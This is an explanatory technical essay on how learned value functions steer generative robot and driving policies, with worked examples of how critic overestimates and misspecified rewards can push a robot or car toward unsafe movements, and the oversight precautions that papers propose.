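# Generative robot and driving policies trained with learned value functions: safety risks and oversight

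## What these policies are and why their value estimates matter for safety

Generative robot and driving policies are machine-learning models that turn what a robot or vehicle observes into a movement, by sampling from a learned distribution of movements. The model starts with random noise and reshapes it into a movement, a technique that comes from image generation. Such a policy usually learns first by imitating recordings of people doing the task. Many developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, which measures how well things went with a number called the reward and makes high-reward behaviour more likely. This training often relies on a second learned model, the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or a movement. If that estimate is wrong, training can push the policy towards a harmful movement.

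To train a robot arm to open a kitchen drawer, people might first steer it by remote control through a few hundred attempts, and later let it make more attempts by itself. Someone watches each recording and marks it as a success or a failure, and software converts the mark into rewards. A neural network, the value function, learns from these attempts and rewards to predict, at any point in an attempt, how it will turn out. Further training uses the predictions to shift the policy towards movements that score well, perhaps gripping the handle in the middle rather than at one end. The motors then carry out whatever movements the policy produces.

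The same steps apply to a car that has to pass a parked van. The recordings come from human drivers, some of whom pulled out at once while others waited. The reward is a score that adds points for progress and deducts them for a collision or a harsh swerve. The value function estimates the score each possible path will earn, and the policy learns to produce paths with high estimates. If no recording shows a child stepping out from in front of the van, nothing in the data counts against a fast pass 30 centimetres from its side.

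Developers have good reason to accept the added complexity. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) implemented the full method on real robots at the company Physical Intelligence. People labeled whether each attempt succeeded, and these labels supplied the reward. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, in one case for 13 hours straight. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

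### State, reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the situation, the action $a_t$ is the command that the policy issues, and the reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number assigned to that step. Strictly, a state includes everything that affects what happens next, while a camera provides only an observation. Amin and colleagues treat states and observations as the same and acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is a large simplification in the van example, where the child is part of the state but missing from the image.

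The total reward from a whole attempt, the return, is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which compares ways to train such policies, uses 0.99. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, a penalty two seconds (100 steps) ahead then counts 37% as much as the same penalty now. Amin and colleagues leave the discount out.

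Two versions of the value function are in use, and Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) define both in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*. Written with the return $G$, they are

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

$V$ is the return to expect, on average, from state $s$ if the policy $\pi$ carries on as usual. $Q$ is the return to expect if the next action is $a$ and the policy carries on as usual after that, with $s'$ standing for the state that follows. Their difference is the advantage,

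$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In practice a network called the critic learns $V$ or $Q$ from data, so every one of these numbers is an estimate.

In *π∗0.6*, each step has a reward of −1, a successful ending adds no further penalty, and a failed ending adds a large one. On a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. Say the drawer arm typically needs 40 more steps, so $V = -40$. It takes hold of the handle, and ten steps later the critic's estimate is −25. The advantage of that movement is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, or five steps saved. If the gripper slips instead and the estimate ten steps later is −60, the advantage is −30. Amin and colleagues estimate advantages this way, after rescaling the values to lie between −1 and 0.

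If the arm yanks the drawer open in 20 steps and throws the cutlery on the floor, a rater who counts any open drawer as a success gives the yank an advantage of about +20, because the reward has a term for time but not for force. A stricter label can fix this, but someone has to think of the failure beforehand. For espresso, Amin and colleagues count a spilled coffee or a dropped portafilter (the handle that holds the ground coffee) as a failure.

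Much of this training is offline reinforcement learning: the policy learns from a fixed set of records $\mathcal{D} = \{(s, a, r, s')\}$ and makes no new attempts while it learns. A common form of the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \mu\right) \right].$$

The first term favours actions with high estimated value. The second subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from $\mu$, the behaviour in the recordings. A larger $\beta$ gives the value estimates more weight relative to the penalty. Learning from recordings is appealing for robots and cars because a half-trained policy does not have to learn to avoid real obstacles by trial and error. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the learner cannot collect new data to correct its mistakes, so a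 value estimate that is too high stays too high.

### From random noise to a movement

An action for a robot arm is a list of numbers, for instance one target angle per joint. A flow-matching policy starts from a list $x^0$ of the same length filled with random numbers and shifts it in $K$ small steps. Shon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport*, write each step as

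$$x^{k+1} = x^k + \tfrac{1}{K}\, v_\theta\left(s, x^k, \tfrac{k}{K}\right).$$

Here $v_\theta$ is a neural network that takes the state and the partly formed action and outputs the direction and speed at which the action should change. After the last step (Shon and colleagues use ten), the list is the finished action. To train the network, software picks a recorded action $a$ and a list of noise $z$, blends them in a random proportion, and adjusts the network until its output for the blend is close to $a - z$, which points straight from the noise to the action.

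Diffusion policies use a related method. In training, noise is added to recorded actions and a network learns to remove it. To produce an action, the policy starts with a list of random numbers and removes the noise in steps. According to Nahim and colleagues, this takes 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, compared with one for a conventional policy. The extra computation is a problem when a motor needs a new command every few hundredths of a second. Flow matching can usually work with fewer evaluations.

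Generative policies are useful because many tasks have more than one good solution. A conventional policy handles such tasks badly because it outputs a bell curve over actions, with a single peak. Nahim and colleagues describe an obstacle that can be passed on the left or the right, where a single-peaked policy tends to favour something in between. In the van example, suppose half the recorded drivers swing out two metres and keep going, while the other half stay in lane and stop. Their average is a one-metre swing at half speed into the van's rear corner, a path that no driver took. A generative policy can turn some samples of starting noise into pulling out and the rest into stopping, with hardly any actions in between.

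A policy can easily lose that ability when developers compress it into a single step, which they do because many sampling steps are often too slow for real-time control. Shon and colleagues tried several ways of compressing a policy on a toy problem with two good actions and a mediocre region between them. A simple method that matched outputs one by one and gave more weight to high-value actions produced a policy that collapsed to the mediocre region. Their own method kept both good actions by fixing in advance how much of the policy's output each one should receive.

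Randomness also makes testing harder. The same scene can produce a different movement on the next run, and if each run has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous movement, fifty test runs have about a 60% chance of missing it.

The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot motions. According to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, VLAs began with RT-2 in 2023, and leading systems now produce actions by flow matching as the default. The input is one or more camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's own joint positions. The output is typically an action chunk, $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$, which contains the next $H$ actions, produced all at once. Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors, and they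 let a model that computes a few times a second drive motors that need commands far more often. The model in *π∗0.6* issues joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second. At that rate a chunk of 40 actions lasts 0.8 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Unless the system replans part-way through, the last actions in the chunk are based on an image almost 0.8 seconds old.

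### Four sources of harm

In December 2024, Zhang and colleagues described the central worry in a short appendix on societal impact. Value training and reward labelling are both uncertain, they wrote, so developers risk "aligning generative models with harmful Q-value functions". They ask for caution at every stage, from data collection and reward labelling to training the Q-function and using the finished policy. They give reasons for this concern but do not measure it. They ran their experiments on simulated benchmarks and list as a limitation that they did not consider suboptimal Q-functions, which are the subject of their warning.

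A critic can learn wrong values even when every label is correct. It may assign a high value to wrenching a drawer handle sideways because the recordings contain no example that would correct the estimate. Shon and colleagues describe this as the usual risk in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy may behave poorly outside the situations its data covers, especially if the critic misjudges actions the data doesn't support. Their method copies high-value actions from a policy that stays close to the recordings, which should reduce the problem, but they say careful validation is still necessary.

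Wrong labels are harder to notice because the critic can predict them accurately. The yanked drawer is an example, and a more accurate critic would only make the yank more likely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists autonomous driving among the areas where a badly specified reward can have unintended consequences. Wrong labels can also come from automation. Some developers train a small reward model to copy the judgements of a large vision-language model, and *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) cautions that the copy could inherit the larger model's biases.

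A policy can fail in conditions its training data never covered, even if its labels and values were sound for everything in that data. The child in front of the van is an example. *QuoVLA* (2026) lists failures under such shifts among its risks, alongside unintended physical contact, and *NoTVLA* (2025) warns against use outside tested environments. Kadam and Parsa report that two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded on more than 90% of tasks in a standard simulated benchmark but on none once testers moved the objects slightly.

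Deliberate misuse can cause harm even when the policy works exactly as its operator intends. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this risk. Zhang and colleagues mention illegal and unethical uses, and *ElasticFlow* (2026) names weaponization. *SafeExplorer* (2026), on safer training for physical robots, calls its own potential for dual use narrow. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) dismisses high misuse risk because its model is a domain-specific driving policy, and *R²E* (2026), on automated reward design, says its work poses no such risk. The last two are one-line answers to a conference checklist, so they are weak evidence of safety. Being domain-specific is also little reassurance for a policy that steers a car. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) omits a discussion of societal impact because its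 experiments were all simulated. Shon and colleagues also ran only simulated experiments, but they included such a discussion.

### Physical stakes and proposed precautions

Unlike a wrong sentence on a screen, a wrong movement has force and speed, and nobody can take it back. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that learning on real robots is slow, wears out equipment and makes every reset costly, so developers get fewer chances to find a fault before it matters. *ElasticFlow* treats the rapid jitter of some diffusion policies as a possible hazard to people working beside the robot.

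These papers recommend precautions but give no figures for how much each would help. For safety-critical use, Shon and colleagues propose auditing datasets for what the recordings contain and lack, setting safety constraints to suit the particular environment, and using out-of-distribution monitoring to detect when the policy meets situations unlike its training data. *Physical AI* also recommends keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour during training, to limit over-optimistic values. For operation, *NoTVLA* recommends a bounded workspace and human oversight, and *QuoVLA* recommends a risk assessment for each environment. *ElasticFlow* recommends hardware emergency stops and filters that reject harmful instructions.

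*Physical AI* is firmest that penalties for unsafe behaviour cannot replace independent limits, collision detection, emergency stops and human takeover, though they can help a policy learn where the boundaries lie. For the drawer arm, that means a force limit in the motor controller that applies however high the estimated value of a yank is.

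## How a value function changes what the policy does

An overestimate in the critic can cause harm only if it affects the robot's behaviour. The size of that effect depends on how much weight developers give the critic relative to the recordings, and on how they connect the critic to the policy.

### The best policy under the objective

The offline objective given earlier has an exact solution, which shows what that weight does. For one state $s$, the problem is to choose action probabilities that add up to 1 and maximise

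$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)},$$

where $\mu$ is again the behaviour in the recordings. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to each probability must therefore equal the same constant $c$ for every action:

$$Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + 1\right) = c.$$

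Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\mu(a|s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Z(s)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues put the advantage $Q - V$ in the exponent instead. The policy is the same, because $V$ is equal for all actions in a state.

If the critic overestimates an action's value by $\delta$, the formula multiplies that action's odds against every other action by $e^{\beta\delta}$. Rarity in the recordings is weak protection against a large overestimate, because it lowers the odds only proportionally while the overestimate raises them exponentially. An action that $\mu$ never takes keeps probability zero whatever value the critic gives it, but a network that generates continuous movements rarely gives any movement a probability of exactly zero.

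The car behind the parked van can wait, pull out slowly or squeeze past at speed. Drivers in the recordings do these 70%, 29% and 1% of the time, and the critic values them at 1.0, 0.8 and 3.0. In this example, the first two values are correct, but the third should be −5 because the car sometimes hits someone when it squeezes past.

| $\beta$ | Wait | Pull out slowly | Squeeze past | Policy's value, by the critic | Policy's true value |
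|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recordings) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 69% | 23% | 7% | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 49% | 13% | 38% | 1.73 | −1.30 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.4% | 97% | 2.94 | −4.84 |

A developer who measured progress by the critic's estimates would see steady improvement from top to bottom. With the correct estimate of −5, the same formula at $\beta = 2$ would reduce squeezing past to about one time in 15 million.

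No value of $\beta$ is safe in general, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) therefore divides the critic's output by its average size in each dataset. This makes settings comparable across tasks but does not correct an estimate that is too high relative to the others.

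Developers cannot compute $Z(s)$ for a real robot. A chunk of 40 commands for two arms with seven motors each is a list of 560 numbers, and the sum would have to cover every possible list. Developers instead use approximations, which differ mainly in which actions the critic scores and when it scores them.

### Copying high-value recordings more heavily

In advantage-weighted regression, the policy still learns by imitation, but some recordings count for more than others. Zhang and colleagues call their version GMPO (Generative Model Policy Optimization). For each recorded action, software computes the advantage, converts it into a weight and multiplies the ordinary diffusion or flow-matching error by that weight:

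$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}}{Z(s)}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(\theta)\right].$$

In the van example at $\beta = 2$, squeezing past has an advantage of about 2.04. Its weight before dividing by $Z$ is 59, compared with 1.1 for waiting and 0.7 for pulling out slowly. One reckless recording in a hundred therefore accounts for 38% of the total weight, as in the table.

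A critic error in this method amplifies an action that a person or robot took. The critic scores only recorded actions when it sets the weights, so overestimating an unrecorded action has no direct effect. The policy can still blend neighbouring recordings, but all its training targets come from the data. After training, the policy runs without the critic.

The method also does a poor job of removing bad behaviour. The exponential weight is always positive, so the policy copies even a terrible recording a little. Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) argue in *IDQL* that very flexible models can learn to reproduce every training example regardless of its weight. Weighting did not help when they tried it on a diffusion model.

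Zhang and colleagues disagree, claiming that weighting works about as well as the alternative. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert level, GMPO averaged 82.7 and their re-implementation of IDQL averaged 78.3. Scores varied between runs by about as much as this gap, so the result supports their claim but doesn't show that weighting works better. Neither group tested whether a low weight reliably removes a specific dangerous behavior from the policy. Until someone does, deleting a dangerous recording is a better precaution than trusting the critic to give it a low weight.

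### Following the critic's slope

A critic is a differentiable network, so software can calculate how its estimate would change if each number in an action changed slightly. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_a Q$, points towards actions with higher estimates. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *VGFM*, show how it fits the optimum. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and differentiating with respect to the action gives

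$$\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a|s) = \nabla_a \log \mu(a|s) + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The first term pulls an action towards recorded behaviour and the second pulls it towards higher estimated value.

Wang and colleagues put both pulls into a single training loss, in a method called Diffusion-QL:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[Q(s,a)\right].$$

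The policy turns random noise into an action, the critic scores the action, and backpropagation carries the gradient of that score through every denoising step to the policy's weights. Because the policy generates these actions itself ($a\sim\pi_\theta$), the critic may score actions unlike any in the recordings.

Suppose every recorded pull on the drawer uses less than 25 newtons, and the harder pulls finish sooner. The critic's estimate rises with force and may well keep rising beyond 25 newtons, where there are no recordings to correct it. Each update moves the policy towards a slightly harder pull. Only the imitation term counteracts this, and a larger $\alpha$ reduces that term's relative weight.

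Wang and colleagues saw a mild version of this on a toy problem with 10,000 recorded actions in four tight clusters. A policy with 50 denoising steps stayed inside the clusters while it moved to the best one, but a policy with two steps put some actions near areas with no data. They used five steps in their main experiments to save computation.

Zhang and colleagues compared gradient training with weighted regression. The two have the same ideal solution, but weighted regression averages over recorded actions, while gradient training averages over the policy's own actions. Their gradient method, GMPG (Generative Model Policy Gradient), averaged 87.3 across nine tasks, compared with 82.7 for GMPO, their weighted regression method. For a one-legged hopping robot with mediocre recordings, they tracked how likely the recorded actions were under each policy. GMPG started close to the recordings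 and then moved further from them than GMPO did. It scored 101, compared with 75 for GMPO, whose results varied widely between runs.

Researchers conclude that gradient training follows the critic more aggressively and moves the policy further into regions with little data. They consider this useful exploration when the recordings are mediocre, but found that it did slightly worse when the recordings were already good. Both results come from simulation, where an action far from the data can lower the score but cannot injure anyone. On a physical robot, the same tendency would lead the policy to the actions whose value estimates have the least evidence behind them.

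Gradients that pass through many denoising steps can also destabilise training. Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-Flow* on toy data arranged in spirals. With a strong imitation term, the policy reproduced the spirals accurately. When they weakened that term to give the critic more influence, training became severely unstable. Compressing the policy into a single step made training steadier, but the policy could no longer reproduce the spirals.

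*FlowDPG*, by Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Skild AI, avoids the long chain. Software blends noise $x_0$ and a recorded action $a$ into a partly formed action $x_t$, as in ordinary flow matching. It then estimates the finished action in one jump from the network's current output:

$$\hat a = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,s).$$

Two critics score this estimate, and software takes the gradient $g$ of the lower score. It moves the estimate a set distance in that direction,

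$$a^* = \hat a + \kappa\,\frac{\lVert a - x_0\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert + \varepsilon}\,g,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the size of the move and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Finally, the network learns to aim partly at the shifted action and partly at the recorded one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\lVert v_\theta - (a^* - x_0)\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert v_\theta - (a - x_0)\rVert^2.$$

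The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises gradually, because the critic is unreliable early in training.

Dividing by $\lVert g\rVert$ limits the harm a very steep critic can do, because no single update can move the target further than the set distance. But a weak slope, which may be mostly error, then moves the target almost as far as a strong one. When Shi and colleagues removed this scaling, success on their main robot task fell from 92% to 76%. Success fell to 80% when they instead removed an extra loss that keeps the one-jump estimate accurate, because the critic then scored actions further from the data.

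Koirala and Campbell assume only that the critic's slope is meaningful near the recordings, and they rely on the imitation term to keep the policy there. Shi and colleagues do not explicitly confine the policy to the demonstrations, because they think reinforcement learning is partly meant to go beyond them. But they acknowledge that a learned critic has no guarantee outside its data.

The policies in *FlowDPG* and GMPG run without the critic once training ends. According to Zhang and colleagues' overview, Diffusion-QL still uses the critic after training, generating several actions and using the critic's scores to choose between them.

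### Adding a label for good actions

The method behind *π∗0.6*, called RECAP, uses the critic to sort recordings into two groups. As in the drawer example, the reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty, $C_{\text{fail}}$, at the end of a failed attempt. It measures time and task success and has no separate term for harm. Harm is penalized only if it leads a rater to mark the attempt as a failure, and the penalty is then the same $C_{\text{fail}}$ as for running out of time. For box assembly, Amin and colleagues had raters judge the finished box on several criteria, including damage, and then combined their answers into one yes or no.

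The value function serves mainly to identify which movement caused a later failure. If the robot grips the espresso machine's portafilter at a bad angle, it may not fail until it tries to insert the portafilter, but Amin and colleagues want the training signal to mark the grip as the mistake. The predicted value should drop at the grip, which gives that movement a negative advantage.

For each recorded movement, software estimates the advantage as in the drawer example, but looks 50 steps ahead. Movements whose advantage exceeds the task's threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive"; the others get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In operation, the value function does not run, and the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the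 kind of movement that had that label in training.

The size of an overestimate hardly matters here, because a label has only two values. If the policy learns the labels perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(a\,|\,s,\text{positive}) = \mu(a|s)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\,|\,s,a)}{P(\text{positive}\,|\,s)}.$$

The fraction can be at most one divided by the share of movements with a positive label. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of new attempts get a positive label. If 40% of movements behind the van also get one, the probability of squeezing past can rise from 1% to at most 2.5%, whether the critic assigns it a value of 3 or 300. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, a value of 300 would make squeezing past almost certain.

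A stricter threshold weakens this protection. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations gave a reliable but slow policy, Amin and colleagues labeled only about 10% of the data positive. The maximum factor is then ten, and much of the data labeled negative is careful, successful work that was merely slow. They can also amplify the label's effect when the robot runs. They report that high settings push movements to the edge of what the policy has learned and can make them overly aggressive, so they use moderate settings.

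Within one round of training, all of RECAP's targets come from the recordings. Over several rounds the recordings change, because the improved policy makes new attempts and software adds them to the data. If the value function overestimates a movement, the error can therefore grow from round to round. But each new attempt shows the movement's actual result, so the error should shrink if raters notice the harm and mark the attempt as a failure.

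Amin and colleagues measured success rates and successful completions per hour. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the harder laundry task, which they scored on button-up shirts. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised completions per hour by 50%. For box assembly, completions per hour fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. In a separate test, they started with the shirt in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

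The collar experiment is the most encouraging of these for safety because it shows that raters can train out a specific fault once they know to look for it. The results include no measurements of force, near misses or objects knocked over. Much of the gain was in speed, and on the T-shirt task the robot became so fast that operators found it hard to step in and correct it.

### Picking the best of several samples

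IDQL keeps the critic out of the policy's training altogether. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train a diffusion model to imitate the recordings and train a critic separately. When the robot has to act, the model generates $N$ candidate actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value:

$$\pi(s) = \underset{a_i\sim\mu(a|s),\; i=1,\dots,N}{\arg\max}\; Q(s,a_i).$$

If the critic wrongly ranks a rare action highest, the robot takes that action whenever it appears among the candidates. For an action with probability $p$, the chance of this is

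$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this probability is 15% for 16 samples and 47% for 64. In the van example, a $\beta$ of roughly 1.4 or 2.2 gives the same probabilities. Choosing the highest-valued sample depends only on how the values rank, so the policy would squeeze past just as often if that action's value were 1.1, only slightly above the 1.0 for waiting, as it would if the value were 3.0.

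The probability of squeezing past at least once also grows each time the choice comes up. Over ten such choices, it is about 10% for a policy that takes one sample per choice and 80% for one that takes 16. A developer who raises $N$ to improve performance also makes it more likely that the candidates include the action the critic overestimates most. If the critic ranks squeezing past last, though, the same procedure almost never selects it, because all 16 candidates would have to be that action.

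The robot can only take actions that the imitation model produces, although an imperfect model sometimes produces actions unlike any in the recordings. The critic must run every time the robot acts, and as Zhang and colleagues note, the total computation grows with the number of candidates, $N$. But engineers can replace a faulty critic or lower $N$ without retraining the policy. They can also log every rejected candidate with its score, so that investigators have a record of why the robot chose a particular movement.

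### Steering the starting noise

Given the same state and starting noise, a flow-matching policy always produces the same action, and many diffusion policies can run this way too. Choosing the noise therefore chooses the action. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto et al., 2025) uses this to improve a robot without changing its original policy. Its method, DSRL, adds a small second policy that selects the noise $w$ based on the state. The frozen original policy turns $w$ into an action, the robot carries it out, and the reward trains a critic that estimates the value of each choice of noise. The small policy learns to select noise with high estimates.

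In some experiments, training a small policy to choose the original policy's input noise raised success on a real robot from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts. This method needs no access to the original policy's weights, only the ability to submit noise and observe the resulting action. When the robot runs, the small policy replaces the random draw, so the basic method no longer needs the critic. *OGPO* (2026) describes a variant, DSRL+, that uses the critic to choose the best of several candidates from the small policy.

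Freezing the original policy is less safe than it sounds. Suppose 1% of random draws lead to squeezing past the van. If the critic overestimates that outcome, the small policy can learn to select one of those draws every time, which turns a 1% action into a certain one without changing the driving model. The distribution of the robot's actions may also differ from the demonstrator's. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that the two match only when the original policy's noise comes from the standard bell-curve distribution.

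Steering also undermines earlier safety tests. If the original developer tested the policy with random noise, the results apply to a mix of actions that the steered robot no longer produces. Anyone who adds steering would need to repeat the tests on the combined system.

### The methods compared on one robot task

Shi and colleagues compared most of these methods on one task, using the same recordings, reward and basic network. Two robot arms had to take a pair of AirPods from a tray, put them into their charging case with millimetre precision, then close the case and set it in place. Each method had 25 attempts in the main comparison.

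| Method | How the critic acts | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No critic | 64% |
| DSRL | Selects the noise | 68% |
| RECAP | Labels recordings | 72% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights recordings | 76% |
| QAM | Gradient, applied at every flow step | 80% |
| FlowDPG, offline | Gradient, at a one-jump estimate | 88% |
| FlowDPG, with online training | Same, plus new attempts | 92% |

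In the AirPods comparison, each attempt is worth four percentage points, so RECAP and weighted regression differ by a single attempt. Amin and colleagues found the opposite order in their laundry-folding tests, where RECAP completed far more items per hour than weighted regression. Each group found its own method best. The AirPods comparison also puts RECAP and DSRL at a disadvantage, because Shi and colleagues trained all the rival methods without new attempts on the robot, which both methods normally rely on.

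A second evaluation, with 50 attempts each for imitation, QAM and FlowDPG, gives firmer support for FlowDPG's lead. FlowDPG succeeded 86% of the time after offline training and 90% after online training. The online result was about ten points higher than QAM's after the same training. On a second task, cooking scrambled eggs, offline training raised FlowDPG's stage-completion score from 64% to 86%.

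Shi and colleagues attribute the advantage of gradient training to the policy's ability to depart from the recorded movements. Weights and labels helped with opening the case, where the robot mainly had to pick the better of several recorded ways to do it. They helped less with pushing the earbuds in. Insertion of the right earbud succeeded about 69% of the time with imitation, 70% with RECAP and 84% with offline FlowDPG. If this explanation is right, developers cannot easily separate the benefit of gradient training from its risk, since both come from movements that nobody demonstrated.

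The success rates cannot show how often that risk materialised. The robot could try again after a mistake within the same attempt, so an attempt could still count as a success if it dropped an earbud and picked it up again.

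## How value estimates become wrong, and how training limits the damage

The way critics learn can produce the overestimates behind the squeezing car and the hard pull, even when every reward label is correct.

### Learning from its own estimates

Most critics learn partly from their own predictions, a technique called bootstrapping or temporal-difference (TD) learning. For each recorded step, software computes a target

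$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q(s', a')$$

and adjusts the critic until $Q(s,a)$ is close to $y$. Here $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the critic, and $a'$ is an action in the next state $s'$. For the drawer arm, the value of reaching for the handle is then the reward for reaching plus the critic's own estimate for the grip that follows. Each such update, called a backup, passes information one step back from the end of the task. It passes errors back too.

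The choice of next action $a'$ in the training target strongly affects what the critic learns. *SeeQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the options for robots. SARSA uses the next recorded action, so the critic learns the value of the recorded behaviour. To learn the value of better behaviour, the target should use the action with the highest estimated value. Searching every possible action chunk is infeasible, so *SeeQ* samples eight from the policy and uses the one with the highest estimate.

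Using the critic's highest estimate to set the training target biases the target upwards. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average 1.54, because it is the one with the largest positive error. With eight actions, the average is 1.42.

Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. If the estimates in the next state are already too high by $B_n$ on average, and carry fresh errors of the same size, the new estimates are too high by

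$$B_{n+1} = \gamma\,(B_n + 1.54), \qquad\text{which approaches}\qquad \frac{0.99 \times 1.54}{1-0.99} \approx 152.$$

The bias is about 15 after ten backups and 97 after a hundred. If the largest possible reward per step were 1, no real return could exceed 100, so the critic would be predicting returns that cannot occur. Real networks usually have less bias than this because they average errors over many similar recordings. In the formula, the bias depends heavily on the number of backups. Backing up once every 50 steps instead of every step lowers its limit from 152 to 2.4.

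Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, used a simulated combination lock to compare critics that bootstrap at every step with critics that bootstrap every 64 steps. The policy must choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. The critics that bootstrapped at every step had larger value errors, and the performance of their policies fell faster as the lock grew longer.

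More data did not fix the problem on simulated robots. Park and colleagues trained four standard methods, three of them with value functions, on up to one billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks. The researchers had checked that the recordings covered the necessary behaviour, so missing data is unlikely to explain the failures.

### Actions missing from the recordings

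Errors tend to shrink for actions that appear often in the training data, because each appearance pulls the estimate towards a new target. For an action that never appears, the estimate is whatever the network extrapolates, and no recorded result corrects it. The extrapolation may be too low or too high, but a policy moves away from underestimated actions and towards overestimated ones, so the errors it acts on are mostly overestimates. When the policy also supplies $a'$, those overestimates enter the next round of targets.

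Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this an amplification loop. In offline training, the policy makes no new attempts that could interrupt it. To measure the resulting drift, they trained three diffusion policies from the same starting point and marked out the region containing about 95% of the imitation policy's actions. After training, the share of actions outside this region was 6.8% for the imitation policy, 16.8% for a policy trained to maximise the critic's score, and 31.3% for one trained by advantage-weighted regression. The critics rated actions outside the region higher than those inside it.

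The order is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that weighted regression stayed closer to the data than gradient training did. One possible reason is that heavy weights on a few unusual recordings pull the policy to the edge of the data. The measurement also shows only that the outside actions were uncommon and that the critic scored them highly, not whether they were bad.

Generative policies can easily produce uncommon actions, because any noise sample can land in the tail of the distribution the network learned. These actions can affect the critic's training in the method of Shon and colleagues, where the training target uses a new action sampled from the policy. They can also cause errors during operation. Lin and colleagues had a critic choose among candidate actions from an imitation policy on a simulated cube-moving task. The success rate was 5% with one candidate, 77% with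 four and 62% with 32. They think that larger sets contain more actions unlike the data, which the critic often overrates. Choosing at random among 32 candidates gave only 7%, so the critic still helped at that size despite its errors.

The parked van example shows how a rare hazard can go undetected at every stage of the process. Suppose a child steps out in one in 2,000 passes, and the logs contain 1,000 passes, all at 15 to 25 km/h. There is a 61% chance that no child appears in any of them. The reward gives 10 points for a slow pass and 11 for the fastest recorded one, and both labels are correct. The critic learns that faster is better and extrapolates to 13 points at 40 km/h.

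At 40 km/h the car can't stop for the child. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 points, the average penalty is 5 points per pass, and the true value of the fast pass is 8. The policy generates a few fast passes by chance, the critic scores them highest, and training makes them more common. Backups then raise the estimated value of approaching the van at speed, because the critic values the next state at 13. A fleet that made 2,000 fast passes a day would hit a child about once a day.

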